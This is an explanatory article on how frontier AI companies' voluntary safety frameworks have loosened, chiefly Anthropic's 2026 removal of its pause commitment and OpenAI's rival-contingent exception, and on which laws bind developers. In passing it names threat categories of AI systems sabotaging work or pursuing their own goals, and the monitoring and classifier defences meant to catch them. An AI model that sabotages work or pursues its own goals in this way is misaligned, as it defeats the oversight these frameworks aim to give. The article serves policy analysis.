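# The absence of binding AI regulation as a reason AI companies give for relaxing their voluntary safety frameworks

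## Voluntary safety frameworks and the laws that apply to frontier AI

A voluntary safety framework is a policy that an AI company writes and publishes about the gravest harm its own models could do, and that it can later withdraw. The framework names the dangers the company tests for, describes how capable a model must be before each danger becomes serious, and sets out what the company will do when a model gets that far. Most companies that publish one are frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level in existence. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2025 some of these companies have loosened their frameworks or made parts of them depend on what rivals do. One reason they give is that no binding regulation, meaning rules that a public authority can enforce with penalties, holds every developer to the same limits.

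### How a framework works

To address the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer first sets a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The July 2026 edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the upper one when it can substitute for the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

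OpenAI's framework is the Preparedness Framework. A companion document for regulators, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sorts models into three tiers of biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the middle tier if it gives a novice meaningfully more help towards a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because each new model would add only a little help compared with the previous month's best, and perhaps none would ever reach that tier.

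Developers cannot let a novice try to build a pathogen with a model's help, so they rely on evaluations, which are tests of related skills such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. OpenAI runs a set of these before it releases a model and decides in advance which scores may indicate that the model has crossed a threshold. A low score helps rule out the ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also has human experts probe the model and, in some cases, brings in outside evaluators. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

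When a model crosses the lower biological threshold, Anthropic applies a package of safeguards it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level 3"). The package includes classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, with exemptions for trusted users such as vetted researchers. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. It guards the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

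A framework constrains a company through if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the whole policy as a promise to the public not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under this promise, the model in the example, which could coach a novice through making a pathogen, would stay unreleased until the classifiers and the security were ready. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, as the next section discusses. OpenAI keeps a version of it, stating that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk.

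Two distinctions recur in this dispute. The first is between unilateral commitments, which a company promises to keep whatever its competitors do, and competitor-contingent commitments, which apply, tighten or loosen depending on what other developers do. Anthropic's commitment to keep its ASL-3 protections is unilateral, while an appendix to the current RSP contains several competitor-contingent commitments. The second distinction is between a model's absolute risk, which is all the risk it poses, and its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other models have already created. Suppose three companies already sell models that can guide a novice to a biological weapon, and a fourth is about to release a similar one. The fourth model's absolute risk is high, but its marginal risk may be small. A developer that looks only at marginal risk can therefore release a model that it would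 have to hold back under an absolute standard.

Anthropic published the first voluntary safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research group GovAI. Governments encouraged the practice at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But no government could penalise a company for breaking these promises. The companies also kept the power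 to rewrite their frameworks, and they use it. Anthropic's policy, for example, has gone through nine versions in under three years.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating frontier AI. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It also covers companies based in California, because it applies to any provider that places AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

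These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, require corrective or risk-mitigation measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also allows the Commission to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it does not require approval before release.

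The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the EU's AI Act, delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. National Law Review notes that the duties on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, kept their original timetable.

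The Act states the systemic-risk duties in general terms, and a code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties bind companies whether or not they sign. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign must show it by other means. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria from their own frameworks. A signatory whose model could help a novice make a biological weapon would therefore need to show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough to meet its own criteria, and the AI Office could disagree. Of the laws discussed here, the Act comes closest to an if-then commitment backed by a regulator.

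In the United States, the rules for frontier AI come from the states. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's published code. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly outside audit. The three statutes share most of their text. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) shows that all three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

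The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is typical of these laws. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how the company defines its thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally every three months, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The risks in question are those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The first cause listed is expert-level help with a biological weapon.

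A developer must have a threshold for a model's ability to give such help. If tests show that its new model has this ability, the developer must publish a summary of what it found and do whatever its own framework prescribes. The statute doesn't require any specific safeguard, and it gives no official the power to stop the release. The version that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amending act replaced that text with the present article. California's bill was also weakened in the legislature, where amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

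A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but nothing in the provision lets the office refuse a filing because the model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The strongest part of these state laws is the duty of a company to comply with its own framework. This duty lets an attorney general enforce the company's published promises, but the company writes those promises. If it wants to promise less, New York law gives it thirty days to publish the new text with a justification. Companies have also separated the document that the law covers from the voluntary one. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it described the framework as a document for specific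 regulatory obligations and left the practices that go beyond the law to its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise handles the California definitions in separate compliance documents. A developer can therefore loosen its voluntary framework without changing the text that a state can enforce. The arrangement can also benefit the public. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk is in the document that serves as its California framework, so a plain breach could lead to a penalty, although OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable.

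Congress has passed no statute on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. In June 2026, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary process through which developers can give the government access to new frontier models. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The commitments in the White House Accord, which companies signed that September, are also voluntary. General laws, such as the ban on deceiving consumers, still apply. A future federal law could override (preempt) the state statutes.

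China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does, and for different reasons. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities, and in practice it cannot launch publicly without them. The rules deal mainly with content, such as political speech, discrimination and false information. They exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public and, unlike voluntary safety frameworks, set no thresholds for catastrophic capabilities.

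No treaty limits what frontier developers may train or release. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets no capability thresholds.

| Rules | Covered developers | Main duties | Can a regulator block a model? | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, presumed from 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Yes, after release (restriction, withdrawal, recall); no prior approval | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |
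| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Publish and follow a framework, publish model reports, report incidents in 15 days | No | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with incidents in 72 hours and registration every two years | No, though a large developer must register to operate | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
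| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, with yearly registration and a yearly outside audit | No | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Registration 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| US federal law | None under a frontier-specific statute | None; voluntary model review | No | None | No statute |
| China, Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Content rules; security assessment and filing for services that can sway opinion | Yes, in practice before public launch | Suspension of the service; fines under other statutes | 15 August 2023 |
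| International treaty | None | None on training or release | No | None | No treaty |

### Four meanings of "there is no binding regulation"

People who use this phrase may be making any of four claims, and only two of them are true without qualification.

The US has no federal law on frontier AI risk. Most of the leading developers are American, and at home they are bound by the laws of individual states. For a company that does business nationwide, the difference between state and federal law is smaller than it sounds, because New York's statute covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state.

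No international agreement binds developers either. Companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Seoul commitments, but these were voluntary pledges. The EU's AI Act has part of the effect of a treaty because it covers American and Chinese companies when they sell in Europe. It constrains developers much less if they keep their models out of the European market.

No law in the United States limits training or release, as opposed to requiring disclosure, except indirectly when a company writes a promise to hold back a model into its own state-law framework. In both California and New York, the legislature's stated intent is to create more transparency, with safety left to depend in part on the care that developers take. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, regards mandatory transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes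 faster than detailed rules can follow (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The claim that no law limits training or release is false in Europe, where a provider must reduce systemic risk and the Commission can take a model off the market. Even so, no jurisdiction in the table requires a developer to obtain safety approval before it trains a model. Of the four claims, this one matters most to the companies' argument, because a developer that fears being overtaken while it holds a model back gets little help from a rule that only requires its rival to publish a risk assessment before release.

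California can already seek penalties, and the AI Office can impose fines. On 17 November 2026, six weeks before New York's RAISE Act takes effect, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The claim that nobody enforces AI regulation is therefore out of date, though it was much closer to the truth when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. At that time, the California law was less than two months old, the AI Office could not yet fine providers of frontier models, and Illinois had not enacted its law. The American penalties are also small. The highest is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a far smaller share for the largest developers, whereas the European fine increases with the size of the company.

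## Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause

For almost two and a half years, Anthropic promised to stop training a model, or hold back its release, if it could not make the model safe enough. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its reasons included the conduct of other developers and the slowness of governments. Anthropic had already added an exception for cases where a competitor had weaker safeguards, which first appeared in a footnote in October 2024.

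### The promise and its exceptions

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) borrowed the idea of safety levels from the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. For each set of dangerous abilities, an AI Safety Level set out the security Anthropic needed before training a model that had them and the safeguards it needed before letting anyone use that model. The company committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could build models but couldn't yet follow the safety procedures for their level.

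The rule was designed to take effect before a model reached the threshold for the next safety level. Anthropic would test a model every three months and each time its effective compute had grown fourfold (effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power). It aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger them while still a factor of six short of the threshold. If a model triggered a test and the security for the next level was not ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff checked for a false alarm. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether the danger justified deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances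 so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic allowed one exception based on other developers' actions. It could envisage loosening the rules substantially in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI itself would help with the defence. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments, and would publish its case as far as it could.

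In its 2023 policy, Anthropic did not treat ordinary competition as a reason to relax its safeguards. It measured risk against a baseline, so it could relax them if, for example, dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. But it left other companies' language models out of the baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It rejected the argument from marginal risk, writing that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

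Version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the pause and described the steps before it. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

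The new exception was in a footnote to the clause on how Anthropic amends its policy. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, because the extra risk from Anthropic's own models would then be small. This 2024 exception required a dangerous competitor with weaker safeguards, rather than something close to a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe, as the 2023 exception had. It rested on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic had earlier rejected. The changelog for version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes but does not mention this one.

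Anthropic's promise already included an exception if a rival behaved badly. To use it, the company had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation.

Williams and Freund call the footnote an "escape clause" and conclude that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They add that many people nevertheless read the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says it removed "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. That description fits the higher safety levels, which Anthropic never defined in detail, better than it fits ASL-3. For ASL-3, the company explicitly wrote in both 2023 and 2024 that it would pause training if the required security was missing.

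Anthropic narrowed the policy twice in 2025 but kept its promise to pause. In March, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In May, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, arguing that someone trying to make a weapon was more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it.

That same month, Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time. Anthropic said the promise had worked, because the need to comply had pushed it to build better classifiers at a reasonable cost to the company. The next threshold was harder to deal with. Under the 2025 versions of the policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to show how it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic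 (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold and removed the pause. The timing shows that the old policy was about to require more of Anthropic, though it doesn't establish a motive.

### How version 3 works

The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Some of them refer to a scale that RAND, an American research institute, devised for the security of model weights. Level 4 would protect against theft by hostile states, and level 5 is the highest.

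| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping to make novel weapons of this kind | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; give policymakers proposals for early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
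| Opportunities for AI systems to sabotage sensitive work | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating research and development | Do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, assess alignment, improve attack testing, publish externally reviewed reports | Make strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own goals, probably with security near RAND level 4 |

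Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry-wide standard for known weapons and for sabotage. It states no such expectation for novel weapons or automated research. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry and cannot guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. The old promise would have mattered most at the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research, because the gap between what Anthropic thinks is necessary and what it will do alone is widest there.

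Anthropic partly replaced the promise with two new documents. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. One goal is to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of rules that get stricter as risk increases. By April 2026 the company had completed two of its first goals, one of which was to launch several long-shot security projects.

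Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover every publicly released model, plus any model used only inside the company that poses significant extra risk. In each report, Anthropic estimates the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research (a "highly capable" model) and omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions.

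Appendix A contains what remains of the commitment to delay, in three scenarios:

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay as long as necessary, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall standard and delay until it can.
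- One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to a highly capable model, and one rival has weak safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor can make a strong argument for safety. A lack of information is also enough to keep the commitments from applying, since both depend on evidence about other companies that Anthropic concedes it will often not have.

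The appendix does not mention regulation. Whether Anthropic must delay depends on how its competitors behave, whether because of a law, a private agreement or their own caution. A statute that forced a careless rival to improve could therefore restore Anthropic's duty to delay, but one that only made the rival publish its plans would not.

### When marginal risk carries the decision

Anthropic can now go ahead with a model even when it judges the risk from the industry's systems to be high, on the grounds that its own model adds little to that risk. If it relies even partly on that argument, it must also use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report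 must be approved by both the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Otherwise the two executives decide and inform both bodies afterwards.

The 2024 footnote was less demanding than these steps in that it required no comparison with competitors and no special vote. But it committed Anthropic to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate, while version 3.0 requires only an account of the company's efforts and sets no minimum.

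Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 was an early test of the new arrangement. Anthropic published it on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the fact that it covers both absolute risk and the marginal risk "given everyone else exists". Because the report covers both, it remains unclear whether Anthropic needed the marginal argument to justify going ahead.

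The risk ratings suggest that Anthropic did not rely on marginal risk in August. It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and a commentary on the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds that neither of the two ratings that went up rose above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", though with less confidence, because the models had become too capable for the best tests. The extra steps apply only when the industry-wide risk is high, and a company that rates the risk from its own models as low can defend those models without citing other companies' models. This is an inference from the ratings, which describe Anthropic's models and not the whole industry, but nothing in these accounts shows that Anthropic relied on marginal risk.

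The same report disclosed a lapse in the kind of protection that Anthropic promises to keep unconditionally. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with the models, and Anthropic did not notice. Neither competition nor a lack of regulation caused the lapse. The public learned of it through a type of report that the old policy did not require.

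### What became stricter and what Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but, as Williams and Freund stress, lowered none of its existing ones. Besides the promise to pause, it dropped the series of increasingly strict safety levels and turned security at RAND level 4 into a recommendation to the industry. It removed the requirement to make a full case about misaligned goals, along with the threshold that triggered it. It also removed the references to radiological and nuclear weapons, without explanation. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high standard that it could lower if rivals did less, whereas under the new one it starts with a lower standard and raises it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

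In return for dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic now discloses more to outsiders. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier developer that gives a structured explanation of its decision to proceed, or that covers internal models as Anthropic's reports do. The commitment to match a rival's better safeguards and the category for sabotage by AI systems are also new. Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because it removed the promise to pause, but it improved as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow.

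They still consider the removal of the pause a real loss. A company that stopped work would have sent a signal that the public and governments could hardly ignore. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends the release would not have the same effect. They also list promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or Board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Such promises would be little burden, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

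Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, sometimes tightening it and sometimes loosening it. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that Appendix A does not cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. But being free to pause is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust did not request a review of the August report.

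METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models, has already reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report, from February. It wrote one review of the text it first received and a second that took into account changes it expected in the public version.

In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel weapons in terms of whether a model could replace scarce specialists. Version 3.4, the latest known edition, took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. It also relaxes the rule on how many staff must see the unredacted text, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

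The least noticeable of these revisions may matter most, because it changes the definition of a highly capable model, on which the main commitments in Appendix A depend. One way to meet this definition is for AI to speed up AI research dramatically. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined this as progress running, or expected by Anthropic to run, at twice the rate it would have had without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much.

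If AI tools doubled the pace of research but the overall pace stayed the same because other sources of progress dried up, Anthropic could cross the threshold under the April wording but not under the July wording. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace may simply continue. This reason is coherent, but the change makes it harder to reach the threshold that triggers the duties to delay and to seek outside review.

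### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's explanations for the rewrite varied. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) attributed it to a combination of ambiguous evidence about risk, "an anti-regulatory political climate" and safeguards that are very hard for one company to achieve. The policy cited a collective action problem among developers. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Of these reasons, only the political climate directly concerns regulation.

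Under any law, a regulator would have the same difficulty as Anthropic in judging how risky the company's models are. The models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

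Yet ambiguity alone did not stop Anthropic from keeping its promise. Under the old policy, if the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, and Anthropic reports that it did so. It says the ambiguity instead made it less persuasive. It had hoped to use each threshold as evidence that other companies and governments should act, but uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one made the case weak. Ambiguity therefore helps to explain why regulation did not come, but it is a reason to drop the promise only if caution is also becoming too burdensome for one company to practise alone.

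Anthropic's complaint about regulation concerns Washington, where safety "discussions have yet to gain meaningful traction". Its announcement credits California, New York and the EU with requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, and counts this as a success of the RSP. In 2023 the company had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help to coordinate safeguards that no company could manage alone. Williams and Freund quote Karnofsky's judgement that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", and reply that a company which believes this should campaign harder for regulation.

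The third reason in the announcement, the difficulty of the safeguards, is mostly about engineering and government help. Anthropic's example is RAND's security level 5, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND calls this "currently not possible" and expects it to need assistance from the national security community. A law requiring level 5 would not make it possible or guarantee that assistance, which intelligence agencies could provide without any new regulation. Level 5 is also more extreme than the standard at issue, because even Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry ask only for security around level 4.

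Anthropic writes that developers need to defend their weights only against attackers outside a credible safety regime, since those inside it would not have to treat one another as threats. An international agreement that bound the states most able to steal a model would therefore make the security problem easier, because each developer would need less protection. A US federal law would not be enough to achieve this.

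Anthropic describes the collective action problem this way: if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Binding rules for everyone would be one remedy. But the policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" and only "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it", a sentence Anthropic kept in July 2026. So Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected this situation, not because a reckless competitor had already forced it to.

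The 2024 footnote also already allowed Anthropic to wait until a rival passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, then lower its own safeguards and argue publicly for regulation. The collective action problem explains why a company would want this option, but not why Anthropic had to remove the promise before anyone had triggered the provision.

The announcement barely mentions a better explanation, which Williams and Freund report as a further justification. A company that evaluates its own models has an incentive to find that they have not crossed a threshold if crossing it means paying for very expensive safeguards or stopping work. The footnote also created an incentive to argue that the marginal risk was small even when it was not. If Anthropic was never likely to pause, a promise to do so could make its risk assessments less honest. Competition makes this problem worse, but a monopolist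 that judged its own products would also have it, as would a company under the laws of California or New York, which leave developers to set their own thresholds. The remedy is to have someone other than the developer make these judgements.

Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough, with countries harmonising their standards. This would require much more of developers than publishing a framework, and when Anthropic rewrote its policy, only the EU's AI Act came close to it.

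## Clauses in other companies' frameworks that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor is careless. OpenAI adopted this clause ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Google DeepMind also routinely considers other companies' models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Meta used to count a danger only if its model was uniquely responsible for it, but has since dropped that test. None of the three companies gives a lack of binding regulation as the reason for these provisions.

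### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens up an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Before it deploys a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified them.

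The exception applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that this could raise the risk to the whole world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. It could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It set four conditions, which it also listed in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025):

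- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival releases a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen, with no classifiers to block such requests. OpenAI's own classifiers stop these requests but also refuse some harmless questions from biology students. Under the exception, OpenAI could loosen its classifiers if it judged that an attacker would use the rival's model instead. It could not drop every safeguard, because it would then be no more protective than the rival.

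The fourth condition is meant to avoid what OpenAI calls a "race to the bottom". It would stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other if everyone could rank safeguards on a single scale, since each company would have to stay more protective than the other. But safeguards differ in kind. One company may have better classifiers and another stricter identity checks, so each could claim to be the more protective. The condition also requires very little when the rival has no safeguards.

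In that case the main protection is the third condition, on overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself. The condition concerns marginal risk, so the case for lowering safeguards is strongest when the two models are about equally capable and accessible. But a rival's model that only just reached High could trigger the exception even if OpenAI's was far more capable, and the protection would then depend on OpenAI recognising that its own model added a good deal of risk.

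An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. A Board committee can review the decision, and the Board can reverse it. Nobody outside the company has to confirm that the rival was careless. Anthropic, by contrast, sometimes needs its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a decision based on marginal risk.

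Outsiders would also struggle to tell how far OpenAI had lowered its safeguards. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard for High capability "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

OpenAI's exception does not mention governments, and it would not lapse if Congress passed a law. Anthropic's 2024 footnote committed the company to press the US government for regulation if it lowered its safeguards. OpenAI's exception includes no such commitment, though the company calls for government rules in policy papers such as *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

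Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke the exception. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, including any public evidence of how well those companies protect their models. The four conditions do not apply to this routine comparison, so a competitor's weak safeguards could change the outcome of a close decision without OpenAI announcing that it had adjusted its requirements. But OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, and a full account would include the comparison if it had been decisive.

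### Whether OpenAI has used the exception, and whether it will last

There is no sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the exception, which it would have to announce. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it changed its safeguards that summer, describes no reduction because of a rival. The changes it describes make the safeguards stricter, and include a monitoring system that adds roughly 20 percent to the computation required for the activity it monitors.

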